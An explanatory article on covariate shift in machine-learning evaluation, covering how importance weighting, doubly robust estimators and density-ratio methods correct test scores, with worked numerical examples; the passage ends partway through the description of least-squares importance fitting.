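# Covariate shift in machine-learning evaluation: detecting it and correcting for it

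## What is covariate shift, and why can it make a test score misleading?

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that a machine-learning model receives, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. It matters for evaluation because developers usually test a model on one collection of examples and then use it on another. They set aside some labelled examples (inputs paired with correct answers) and publish the share that the model gets right as its accuracy. That score is a good guide to the model's accuracy in use only if the inputs it receives there resemble the test inputs.

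An image classifier might be right on 95% of clear images and 70% of blurred ones. Its developers test it on a set in which 80% of the images are clear, so the test score is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Its users take photos on old phones in bad light, and only 30% of their images are clear. Their accuracy is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%, which means the error rate has more than doubled. The 90% score was correct for a mix of images like the one in the test set, and neither the model nor the correct label for any image has changed.

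The change in accuracy depends on the model as well as on the mix of images. For this classifier, reducing the share of clear images by ten percentage points lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. If 95% of users' images were clear, accuracy would be 93.75%, which is higher than the test score. A classifier that was 90% accurate on both clear and blurred images would stay at 90% whatever the mix.

Some terms make this exact. The *source distribution*, P, is the distribution from which the labelled training and test data came. The *target distribution*, Q, is the one on which the model is or will be in use, and usually nobody has labels for it. Both are distributions over pairs of an input X and a label Y. The *risk* of a model f is its expected loss, which Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, define for a distribution P as

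R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) comes from P.

The loss ℓ measures how bad the prediction f(X) is when the true label is Y. With 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is one minus accuracy, so the classifier above has a risk of 0.10 on P and 0.225 on Q. The average loss over a labelled sample is an unbiased estimate of the risk on the distribution the sample came from. A test set from P therefore estimates R(f; P), however large it is. Adding a million source images would give a more precise estimate of the 90% accuracy on P, but accuracy for the users would still be 77.5%.

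### Covariate shift, label shift, conditional shift and overlap

Any joint distribution splits into the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of the label given the input: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x). Under *covariate shift* the distribution of inputs changes and the labelling does not:

P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. The condition applies to each individual input, so accuracy on blurred images as a group may not stay at 70%, since the users' blurred images might be far more blurred than those in the test set. The arithmetic above also assumes that blurred source images and blurred target images differ only in number, and that the same is true of clear images.

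*Label shift* is a change in class frequencies while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: P(y) ≠ Q(y), but P(x | y) = Q(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector whose developers train it in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and run it in January during an outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on X-rays in both months, but more patients have it. Label shift usually changes P(y | x), which covariate shift requires to stay the same. Suppose 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. If 0.1% of all patients have pneumonia, about 0.9% of those who cough have it, but if 5% of all patients have it, that figure rises to 32%.

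*Conditional shift*, also called concept shift or Y|X shift, is any change in the distribution of the label given the input. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, whose names differ across the United States, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region. Some writers use "concept shift" only when the input distribution stays the same and the labelling changes, but in practice both can change at once.

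Whether it is more reasonable to assume covariate shift or label shift depends largely on the direction of causation. Lipton and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from earlier work on causality: covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the label, and label shift suits problems where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. That rule favors label shift for image recognition, since the object in a photograph causes its pixels. But as Dive into Deep Learning points out, both assumptions can hold at once when the input fully determines the label. How common cats are doesn't affect the label of a sharp cat photograph, but it does affect the chance that a blurred photograph of some small animal shows a cat. If class frequencies change along with image quality, the covariate shift assumption is therefore least secure for the blurred images, which matter most here.

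*Overlap* is a separate condition, which requires that every kind of input that occurs under Q also occurs under P. Without it, the labelled data give no information about part of the target. If the developers had tested only on clear images, they could have concluded only that accuracy for their users lies between 28.5% (every blurred image wrong) and 98.5% (every blurred image right). Common examples of covariate shift often lack overlap. One is a model that is used at night but has no night images in its source data. Another is the textbook's cat-and-dog classifier, which is trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. The textbook also describes a real startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Because healthy older men were hard to recruit, the startup took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups were easy to tell apart because of differences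 in age, hormones and diet that had nothing to do with the disease. The textbook judges this shift too extreme for the usual corrections.

### Where the idea came from

The correction for covariate shift was in use before the term existed. Survey statisticians have long drawn samples that deliberately differ from the population. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a course text, gives the example of estimating the number of job openings in a city. Large firms have most of the openings, so it helps to give them a greater chance of entering the sample, but then the plain average over the sampled firms is too high. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson gave a general correction, which divides each sampled unit's value by its probability of entering the sample and adds up the results. A firm with a one-in-ten chance then counts as ten firms, and the estimate of the total is unbiased.

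The machine-learning term "covariate shift" comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). "Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. Shimodaira wanted to fit models rather than score them, and he weighted each observation by the ratio of the input's density in the population to its density in the sample, now usually called the importance weight. He noted the link to sample surveys. A survey designer chooses the inclusion probabilities and so knows them, but the owner of a deployed model has to estimate the ratio from data, and this difference has caused much of the later trouble.

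### What unlabelled target data cannot reveal

Inputs from the target are often plentiful and easy to collect. The developers can tell from users' photographs alone, for instance, that 70% are blurred, but they can't tell whether the classifier is right on 70% of the blurred ones, a figure they carried over from the source. If the true figure among users were 50%, overall accuracy would be 63.5%, and the photographs would look the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats". The inputs do not change, but a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to 10%.

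*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about when target accuracy can be determined. The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows the source distribution, including labels, and the distribution of target inputs exactly, so sample size is not a limitation. Without assumptions about the classifier, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift together uniquely determine Q(y | x).

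Q(x) and Q(y | x) together make up the whole target distribution, so knowing both fixes the error of every classifier. Conversely, if the evaluator's information leaves two possible labellings, A and B, for a problem with classes 0 and 1, then some classifier's error cannot be determined. One such classifier predicts 0 wherever A gives class 1 a higher probability than B does, and 1 wherever A gives it a lower one. On every input where the labellings disagree, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under A than under B, so its error is higher under A. The evaluator has the same information in both cases, so no method can return the correct error for both. Another classifier may have the same error under A and B if the disagreements happen to cancel out, but a method that has to work for any classifier cannot rely on that.

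Covariate shift with overlap passes this test because it sets Q(y | x) equal to P(y | x), which can be learned from the source data. Label shift also passes, through a longer argument that uses the class frequencies. But the two assumptions can give different answers for the same data, as Garg and colleagues show with an example of two Gaussians (bell curves). They don't specify numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Each input is a single number. Class 0 is centred on 0 and class 1 on 2, both with standard deviation 1, and 80% of the source belongs to class 0. The classifier predicts class 1 above about 1.69, the best cut-off for the source. It misclassifies 4.5% of class 0 and 38% of class 1, for a source error of 11.2%.

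The unlabelled target inputs form the same two bells with the proportions exchanged, 20% around 0 and 80% around 2. Under label shift, class 1 has become more common, and the error is 0.2 × 4.5% + 0.8 × 38%, or 31.3%. Under covariate shift, each input keeps the label probabilities it had in the source, and the error is 18.9%. The difference is clearest for inputs near 1, halfway between the centres. In the source, 20% of them belong to class 1. The classifier predicts class 0 there, so it is wrong 20% of the time. That error rate stays at 20% under covariate shift but rises to 80% under label shift.

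Both accounts fit the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data perfectly, and overlap holds in both. (The paper's appendix concludes that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong and results from a sign error. The two errors are equal when the source classes are equally common and the cut-off is at the midpoint.) The exchanged bell curves do seem much more like label shift, since covariate shift would need a strange coincidence to produce them. But that judgement is an assumption about how the data probably arose, and the theorem shows only that some such assumption is needed.

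Other assumptions are possible. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists methods that assume the class frequencies in the unlabelled sample are known, and others that assume the classifier's confidence is accurate on that sample. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that the target distribution is identifiable in a broader family of shifts, under conditions that include every class having a nonzero share of the target. Garg and colleagues propose a method that thresholds the model's confidence, and acknowledge that it too must fail on some shifts.

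Earlier negative results concern a harder task, learning a good classifier for the target rather than scoring an existing one. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions guarantee success when a learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Covariate shift is not enough, even when the source and target inputs are distributed very similarly. It is also not enough when a single simple classifier does well on both distributions. In either case, for any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a labelling under which the algorithm has at least an even chance of producing a classifier that is wrong on the target half the time or more.

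Their simplest example puts the source data on the odd multiples of a tiny number, all with label 0, and the target data on the even multiples, all with label 1. Any interval has nearly the same probability under both distributions. The covariate shift assumption holds, but only because no input occurs in both. A cut-off rule trained on the source predicts 0 everywhere and is wrong on almost all of the target.

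This example breaks overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues observe that the phenomenon remains even if we restore overlap by giving every missing point a very small probability in the source. A finite sample will still hardly ever contain those points. The same sampling problem affects scoring, since a test set with three blurred images satisfies overlap but is nearly useless for estimating accuracy on blurred images. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target.

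Someone with a test score from P and unlabelled inputs from Q has three questions to answer. The first is whether the mix of inputs has changed, which they can determine from the inputs alone, given enough of them. The second is whether the change matters for this model. A jump from 20% to 70% blurred images is harmless to a classifier that handles blurred and sharp images equally well. The third is whether they can correct the score without new labels, which depends on whether P(y | x) still holds on the target and on how many blurred images the test set contained.

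## How does reweighting a test set correct the score?

Reweighting corrects a test score by counting each labelled test example more or less heavily, depending on how common that kind of input is on the target. In the photograph example, blurred images make up 20% of the test set and 70% of what users send, so each blurred test image should count 3.5 times. Clear images fall from 80% to 30%, so each should count 0.375 times. The weighted accuracy is then

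0.8 × 0.375 × 95% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 70% = 77.5%,

which is the users' true accuracy. Nobody had to label a single user's photograph to get it.

### Why the weighted average equals the target risk

The factors 0.375 and 3.5 are values of the density ratio, or importance weight, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Write L for the loss ℓ(f(X), Y), and μ(x) for the average loss among source examples with input x. The proof in Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, reduces in the simplest case to four lines (for continuous inputs, the sums become integrals):

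R(f; Q) = Σ Q(x) E_Q[L | X = x]

= Σ Q(x) μ(x), by covariate shift

= Σ P(x) w(x) μ(x), by overlap

= E_P[w(X) L].

The first line groups the target examples by input. The second replaces the average loss for each input on the target with the average loss for the same input on the source. Covariate shift permits this, because the model makes the same prediction for x wherever x comes from and the labels for x have the same distribution. The third line multiplies and divides by P(x), which is impossible for an input that occurs under Q but never under P. The last line is an average over the source, and the evaluator can estimate it from n labelled test examples:

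R̂_w = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓᵢ.

This estimate is unbiased for any model and any loss, meaning that its average over all possible test sets equals the target risk.

The weights in the photograph example depend only on whether an image is blurred, so they rely on the earlier assumption that users' blurred images differ from blurred test images only in number. Weights have to account for the input variables that are associated with a model's error, which Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) call "prediction error modifiers" in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*.

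Conditional shift is a more serious problem. Suppose the classifier is right on only 60% of users' blurred images. Its true accuracy on users' images is then 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%, but the corrected score is still 77.5%, because neither the weights nor the test labels have changed. The weights leave out the label terms. In the lecture slides *Covariate Shift*, Rosenberg (2021) starts from the ratio of the joint distributions, Q(x)Q(y | x) / [P(x)P(y | x)], in which these terms cancel only under covariate shift. With the full ratio, blurred images that the classifier gets right would have an average weight of 3.0, and those it gets wrong about 4.67, but computing these weights requires target labels.

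In this case the corrected score is at least closer to the truth than the original 90%, but reweighting can also make a score less accurate. If users' images were only slightly blurred and the classifier got 90% of those blurred images right, true accuracy would be 91.5%. The original score would then be 1.5 points too low, and the reweighted score would be 14 points too low.

### The loss of precision

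Even when both assumptions hold, a weighted score is noisier than an ordinary one. Its variance is

Var(R̂_w) = (E_P[w²L²] − R(f; Q)²) / n.

For the photographs, the variance is 0.69/n, so with 1,000 labelled test images the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 labelled photographs from users would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and about 250 of them would be as informative as the whole weighted test set. The weighted estimate is less precise because 200 blurred images carry 70% of the weight.

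Evaluators usually summarise this loss by the effective sample size, which needs only the weights:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single example dominates. For 800 weights of 0.375 and 200 of 3.5, it is 1,000² / 2,562.5, or about 390. In large samples it approaches n / E_P[w²]. The mean squared weight E_P[w²] equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the *chi-square divergence* of Q from P, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This divergence equals the variance of the weights, which is 1.56 in this example. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that 1 + χ² determines both how many samples are sufficient and how many are necessary for an accurate weighted average of a bounded quantity.

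The figure of 390 is too high for this classifier. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that the formula treats the weights as fixed and the weighted quantity as equally variable everywhere, whereas in practice the two are linked. The classifier's results vary much more on blurred images, which have the large weights. The formula also applies to a version of the estimate that divides by the total weight, which the next part describes. For that version, the true equivalent is about 325 target labels.

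The number of input features matters even more. Suppose an input has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and each feature's mean is 0.3 higher on the target than on the source. For any one feature, the two distributions nearly coincide and the mean squared weight is e^0.09, or about 1.09, so a million weighted source labels estimate the score about as precisely as 914,000 target labels would. With all 100 features, the weights multiply and so do their mean squares, giving e^9, or about 8,100. A million source labels are then equivalent to about 120 target labels.

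An evaluator might not notice how bad this is. Half of that mean square comes from inputs at least six standard deviations out in the direction of the shift, where only about one source input in a billion lies. A test set of a million inputs will almost never contain one, so the effective sample size the evaluator computes from the observed weights will usually be several hundred, which is several times too high.

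Variance is a strict criterion when such rare inputs dominate it. Owen cites a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that uses the typical size of the error instead. By that criterion, the required sample size is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Here that is e^4.5, or about 90. But the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only for samples more than six trillion times that size, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

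A better remedy is to weight on fewer features. If the model's error depended on only ten of the 100 features, weights based on those ten would have a mean square of e^0.9, about 2.5, and the million labels would have an effective sample size of about 407,000. The evaluator would need to know which ten features to use.

Changing the sampling distribution would also help, but the owner of a fixed test set can't do that. Owen did so when he simulated a software project with ten tasks to estimate the chance that it takes more than 70 days. He first made every task four times as long on average and reweighted 10,000 runs. The effective sample size was 4.9, and a single run had 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that would set the finishing date if every task took exactly its planned time. With 200,000 simulations, this gave an effective sample size of about 7,470.

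Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove how far a weighted estimate can be from the truth. They assume that the weights are known exactly and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f; Q) ≤ R̂_w + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2(1 + χ²) log(1/δ) / n).

The largest weight, M, appears only in the term that shrinks like 1/n, so very large weights widen the margin only slightly if they are rare enough. Suppose one source input in 10,000 has a weight of 100 and the rest have weights of about 0.99. With a million labels and 95% confidence, a simpler bound that uses only M gives a margin of 12 percentage points, while this one gives 0.4. For the 1,000 photographs, the margin is 13 points, three times the margin based on the standard error, because the bound has to cover the worst case.

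They also prove a lower bound. If the set of models under evaluation includes one that is wrong on every input, then under mild conditions there is a fixed positive probability that some model's estimate is off by at least √(χ²/4n). For the model that is always wrong, the weighted estimate is the average weight, which has variance χ²/n. A better proof therefore could not remove the chi-square divergence from the upper bound.

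The weights often have no upper limit, even when the source and target are bell curves that differ only in their means. For unlimited weights, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the margin takes about 6.3 times as many labels instead of four times as many. The bound requires a finite χ², but for bell curves χ² is infinite if the source's standard deviation is less than about 71% of the target's. In their example, both curves are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the source and 10 for the target. The source seems to cover the middle of the target well, but the largest weight in a sample grows almost in proportion to the sample size. A few extreme points therefore dominate the estimate, however many labels the evaluator collects.

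### Self-normalisation and clipping

The weights average 1 over the whole source distribution, but not necessarily within a particular test set. Suppose that 220 of the 1,000 test images are blurred, instead of 200, and the classifier is again right on 95% of the clear ones and 70% of the blurred ones. The weights now add up to 1,062.5 instead of 1,000. Dividing the weighted totals by 1,000 gives an accuracy of 81.7% and an error rate of 24.6%, which add up to more than 100%.

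*Self-normalisation* solves this by dividing by the total weight instead of n:

R̂_sn = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

With self-normalisation, the accuracy is 76.9% and the error rate 23.1%. Another advantage is that the evaluator needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor. Self-normalisation does introduce a small bias, because the numerator and denominator both vary from sample to sample and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. The bias shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size. For 1,000 photographs it is less than 0.02 percentage points, while the standard error falls from 2.6 points to 2.3, so self-normalisation is worthwhile here.

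Normalising the weights doesn't help when source and target are far apart. Cortes and colleagues consider two bell curves of equal width whose means are far apart relative to the logarithm of the sample size. Nearly all the unnormalised weights are then close to zero, so an event and its opposite both get an estimated probability near zero. Normalising makes the two estimates add up to one, but a single example usually outweighs all the others together.

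*Clipping* replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. This reduces variance but introduces a bias that more data does not remove. If the evaluator caps the photograph weights at 2, blurred images count too little, and the self-normalised accuracy averages 80.7%, which is 3.2 points too high. The standard error falls only from 2.3 points to 1.9. Without normalisation, clipping always makes a model look better than it is, because it only removes loss from the total. In this example, the estimated error rate would be 13.5% instead of 22.5%.

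Clipping is a poor choice here because the large weights are correct. Cortes and colleagues likewise expect clipping to be less useful when large weights reflect the true ratio than when they result from estimation errors. In their experiment, which concerned training, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made results worse.

A gentler alternative, which Shimodaira proposed for training, raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the original 90%, and a power of 1 gives the full correction. With self-normalisation, a power of one half gives 84.2% for the photographs, so it also removes only part of the original error.

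### Choosing between models

Developers often use test scores to decide which model to release, and a shift in the inputs can reverse the ranking. A second classifier that is right on 88% of clear images and 88% of blurred ones scores lower than the first on the test set (88% to 90%) but higher on users' images (88% to 77.5%).

When labelled data are scarce, developers often compare models by cross-validation. They divide the data into several parts and, for each part, train on the others and measure the loss on the one left out. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each left-out example's loss by the weight w(x). They prove that if every part is a single example and the weights are known, the expected result equals the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any loss, model or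 training method.

Tests of weighted cross-validation used it to choose λ, a setting between 0 and 1 that is the power to which the training procedure raises its own weights. In a simulated regression task, a straight line was fitted to a curve using 150 training inputs centred on 1, while the target inputs were centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average squared error on the target was 0.077 when weighted cross-validation chose λ and 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation did. Choosing the best λ in each repetition would have given 0.069. In a simulated classification task, the error rate was 10.8% with weighted cross-validation and 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation, and the best possible rate was 9.0%.

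Real data gave much smaller differences. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 data sets from brain-computer interfaces, where a classifier uses electrical signals from the scalp to decide which of two movements a person intends. The signals change between recording sessions, and the researchers had to estimate the weights from unlabelled data. Compared with ordinary cross-validation, weighted cross-validation lowered the error rate by at most 1.3 points on three data sets and left it unchanged on the other eleven. Those three had only 112 test examples each, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased score does not guarantee a good choice, because the weighted scores also have variance.

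### Combining the weights with a model of the loss

The second line of the derivation equates the target risk with the average of μ(x) over the target, so an evaluator can also estimate that average directly. To do this, they use the labelled source data to fit a model m(x) that predicts the loss from the input, then average its predictions over the unlabelled target inputs. This avoids large weights, but any error in m directly affects the estimate.

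A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. It starts with the average predicted loss on the target and adds a weighted correction from the source, where the evaluator can compare predicted losses with actual ones:

R̂_DR = (average of m(x) over target inputs) + (average of ŵ(x)(ℓ − m(x)) over source examples).

Here ŵ is the evaluator's estimate of the weights. If the evaluator has fitted m and ŵ on separate data, the bias of the result is

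E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) (μ(X) − m(X))].

This is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either the weights or the loss model is exactly right. When both are slightly wrong, it is usually much smaller than either error alone.

Suppose the evaluator estimates the weights as 0.5 for clear images and 3.0 for blurred ones, when the true weights are 0.375 and 3.5. Suppose also that the loss model predicts an error rate of 24% on blurred images, when the true rate is 30%. The true accuracy is 77.5%, but the weights alone would give 80.0% and the loss model alone 81.7%. The doubly robust estimate starts with the loss model's predicted error rate on the target, 18.3%, and adds a correction of 0.2 × 3.0 × (30% − 24%) = 3.6 points. This gives an error rate of 21.9%, or an accuracy of 78.1%, which is 0.6 points too high.

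The method also reduces variance, because the weights multiply only the part of the loss that m does not predict. For the photographs, the gain over self-normalisation is negligible, since blur predicts little about which particular images the classifier gets wrong. The method still depends on the covariate shift assumption, because both halves use the source relation between input and loss. If accuracy on users' blurred images falls to 60%, the doubly robust estimate also stays at 77.5%.

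Morrison and colleagues developed an estimator of this kind for scoring existing models. They build the weights from the probability that an example belongs to the source, which is equivalent to using the density ratio. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses the same construction for training.

### When some source labels are missing

So far every source example has had a label. In medicine, lending and hiring, outcomes are often known only for people selected by an earlier decision. A hospital knows the result of a blood test only if a doctor ordered it. Ulichney and Coston extend the doubly robust estimator to handle these *selective labels* and covariate shift together. They divide the usual weight of each labelled source example by the estimated probability that a source example like it has a label, as in Horvitz and Thompson's correction for surveys.

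This also assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested and that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, testing is unrelated to the outcome. The second assumption fails if doctors order tests because of symptoms missing from the records. The bias again consists of products of the errors in the estimated parts. If each of these errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the bias shrinks faster than the sampling noise, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid for large samples.

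Ulichney and Coston's main experiment used eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care units across the United States. The source was hospital 208, whose patients were close to average in age and ethnicity. The three target hospitals, with between 1,049 and 2,120 patients each, were 443, with younger patients and more African Americans; 199, with more white patients; and 283, with older patients. The researchers trained a random forest on 1,095 patients from hospital 208, using 26 variables such as age group, sex, weight and type of unit, and kept 730 others for testing. They simulated the outcomes, giving older patients a higher risk, and also simulated which source patients had labels. About 30% did, or roughly 220 of the 730, and in successive settings labels became scarcer for older patients. Because the researchers had written the rule that produced the outcomes,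 they could compute the true error at each target hospital.

Their estimator had the smallest bias at all three target hospitals. The estimator of Morrison and colleagues, which corrects only for covariate shift, overestimated the model's error at every target, and the overestimate grew as labelling depended more on age. It probably performed poorly because its formula does not divide by the probability of having a label, so the correction term is only about 30% of its proper size, too small to make up for mistakes in the loss model.

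The advantage was less clear in overall accuracy, measured by root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. An estimator that corrects only for covariate shift did about as well at hospital 443, and one that corrects only for selective labels did about as well at hospital 199. At hospital 283, the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. The covariate shift assumption was also guaranteed to hold, because the same rule produced the outcomes at every hospital.

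Ulichney and Coston then used real outcomes: three blood markers of heart or muscle damage, and low blood oxygen. Labels existed only for patients whose doctor had ordered the test. For one heart marker at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low oxygen at hospital 199, the uncorrected source score was significantly lower than their estimate of the model's error. In several other cases, the doubly robust methods roughly agreed. The true error is unknown because untested patients have no results, so these comparisons can't show which correction is right, only that the choice matters. In further simulations, they made P(y | x) differ between source and target, and every estimator, including theirs, became more biased as the difference grew.

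## How are the weights estimated from samples?

In the photograph example, the evaluator could find the weights by counting, because every image was either blurred or clear. Most inputs don't fall into two groups like this, and almost every photograph is unique. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the density ratio w(x) as a function, using a sample of source inputs and a sample of target inputs, neither of which needs labels.

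Errors in this function carry over into the score. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) splits the error of a weighted score into sampling noise and a bias, E_P[(w − ŵ)L], where w is the true weight, ŵ is the estimated weight and L is the loss. If L lies between 0 and 1, the bias is at most the average absolute error of the weights. Labelling more test examples reduces the noise but not this bias.

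### Why dividing two estimated densities works badly

One approach is to estimate P(x) and Q(x) separately and divide Q(x) by P(x). A kernel density estimator, for instance, puts a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up, but the number of points it needs grows very quickly with the number of features. Division also magnifies errors where source inputs are rare. If the estimate of P(x) is half its true value, the weight doubles, and these inputs often have the largest weights already. Estimating both densities is also harder than necessary, because only their ratio is needed. If test images and users' photos differ only in how many are blurred, the ratio depends on blur alone, but the density of photographs is far too complicated to estimate.

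*Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, by Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, measured the difference on 100 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs. Both sets were normally distributed, but the target mean of one feature was one standard deviation higher. As the number of features rose from 1 to 20, the error from dividing the estimated densities climbed steeply, while well-tuned methods that estimate the ratio directly had smaller errors. When the weights were used to train models on nine benchmark tasks, dividing the densities raised the average error by 7% compared with no weighting, while the paper's own direct method, described below, lowered it by 6%.

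### The domain classifier

The most common direct method trains a *domain classifier* to tell source inputs from target inputs. The evaluator pools n_s source inputs and n_t target inputs and fits a classifier whose output c(x) is the probability that x came from the target. By Bayes' rule, the ideal output is

c(x) = n_t Q(x) / (n_t Q(x) + n_s P(x)).

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) gives the odds, (n_t/n_s) · Q(x)/P(x), and therefore

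w(x) = (n_s/n_t) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

The weight is the classifier's odds times the ratio of the sample sizes, as *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) also derives. Suppose the evaluator pools the 1,000 test images with 4,000 users' photos. The pool has 200 blurred images from the test set and 2,800 from users, so c, the probability that an image came from users, is 2,800/3,000 for a blurred image. The odds are 2,800/200 = 14, and the weight is 14 × 1,000/4,000 = 3.5. For a clear image, the odds are 1,200/800 = 1.5, and the weight is 1.5 × 1,000/4,000 = 0.375.

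The formula uses the probability itself, so a classifier that ranks the images correctly can still give bad weights. The odds are very sensitive near 1, where moving c from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the weight. If the classifier is overconfident and its log-odds are twice what they should be, every weight is squared, apart from a constant factor that self-normalisation removes, and the corrected accuracy is 71.1% instead of 77.5%. If the log-odds are half what they should be, the weights become square roots, and the result is the same 84.2% that Shimodaira's flattening gave with a power of one half. In both cases the classifier still ranks the images correctly, and its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

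An evaluator can correct this by recalibrating the classifier on held-out inputs. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) shows that if the classifier's score always increases with the true ratio, calibration recovers the ratio exactly. But calibration can't restore information that is missing from the score. In this example, a classifier that gives every image a probability of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but it also gives every image the same weight.

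Some evidence suggests that miscalibration is not always a problem. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (2019) reports that the domain classifiers in its experiments were well calibrated without adjustment, and attributes this to their simple, two-class design. However, the check sorted held-out predictions into only ten bins, so if the bins had equal widths, it grouped predictions of 0.98 and 0.99 together.

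Overfitting can also cause errors in the weights. A flexible classifier can memorise which test images were labelled "source" during its training, and then gives those images too little weight. Cross-fitting avoids this by weighting each example with a classifier trained on other examples. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, did not use cross-fitting because its samples were small. It instead used a simple classifier on word frequencies and clipped the weights at their 95th percentile.

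### Kernel mean matching, KLIEP and least squares

True weights make the source look like the target on average: for any function φ of the input, E_P[w(X)φ(X)] = E_Q[φ(X)]. Matching a few such averages, say the mean of each feature, leaves many possible ratios, as Kimura and Hino point out. *Kernel mean matching* matches a very rich set of them at once. It starts from a measure of similarity between inputs, usually the Gaussian kernel

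K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The method then chooses a weight wᵢ for each source input xᵢ to minimise

‖ (1/n_s) Σ wᵢ K(xᵢ, ·) − (1/n_t) Σ K(x′ⱼ, ·) ‖²,

where the x′ⱼ are the target inputs. At any point in the input space, the weighted source inputs should be as similar to that point, on average, as the target inputs are. A standard quadratic solver finds the weights, within limits that the user sets on their size and their average.

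The weakness of kernel mean matching is that it is hard to tune. The result depends on the kernel width σ, but the method produces weights only for the source inputs it was given, so there is no weight function to test on held-out data. Users often set σ to the median distance between inputs, but Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama find no strong justification for this in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*.

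KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, is the method that Sugiyama and colleagues proposed. It models the ratio as a sum of kernels, ŵ(x) = Σ α_l K(x, c_l), with nonnegative coefficients and centres c_l at up to 100 randomly chosen target inputs, because the ratio tends to be large where target inputs are common. Multiplying the source density by ŵ gives an estimate of the target density. KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of this estimate from the true target, which comes down to

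maximising Σ log ŵ(x′ⱼ) over the target inputs, with the average of ŵ(xᵢ) over the source inputs fixed at 1.

This problem is convex, so any local optimum is a global one. To choose the width σ, the evaluator fits ŵ on part of the target sample with each candidate width and keeps the one with the highest average log ŵ on the rest. This cross-validation splits only the target inputs, which are usually plentiful.

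*Least-squares importance fitting* (LSIF), which Kanamori and colleagues introduced, minimises the squared error of the weights. The true weights are unknown, but expanding the square removes the difficulty:

½E_P[(ŵ − w)²] = ½E_P[ŵ²] − E_Q[ŵ] + constant.

The middle term uses the identity E_P[wŵ] = E_Q[ŵ], so both remaining terms are averages that the evaluator can take over the samples. Write the model as ŵ(x) = αᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features or kernels. Let H be the source average of φφᵀ and h the target average of φ. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, adds a penalty of λ‖α‖²/2 against overfitting, and its solution is a single formula:

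α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h, with negative coefficients then set to zero.

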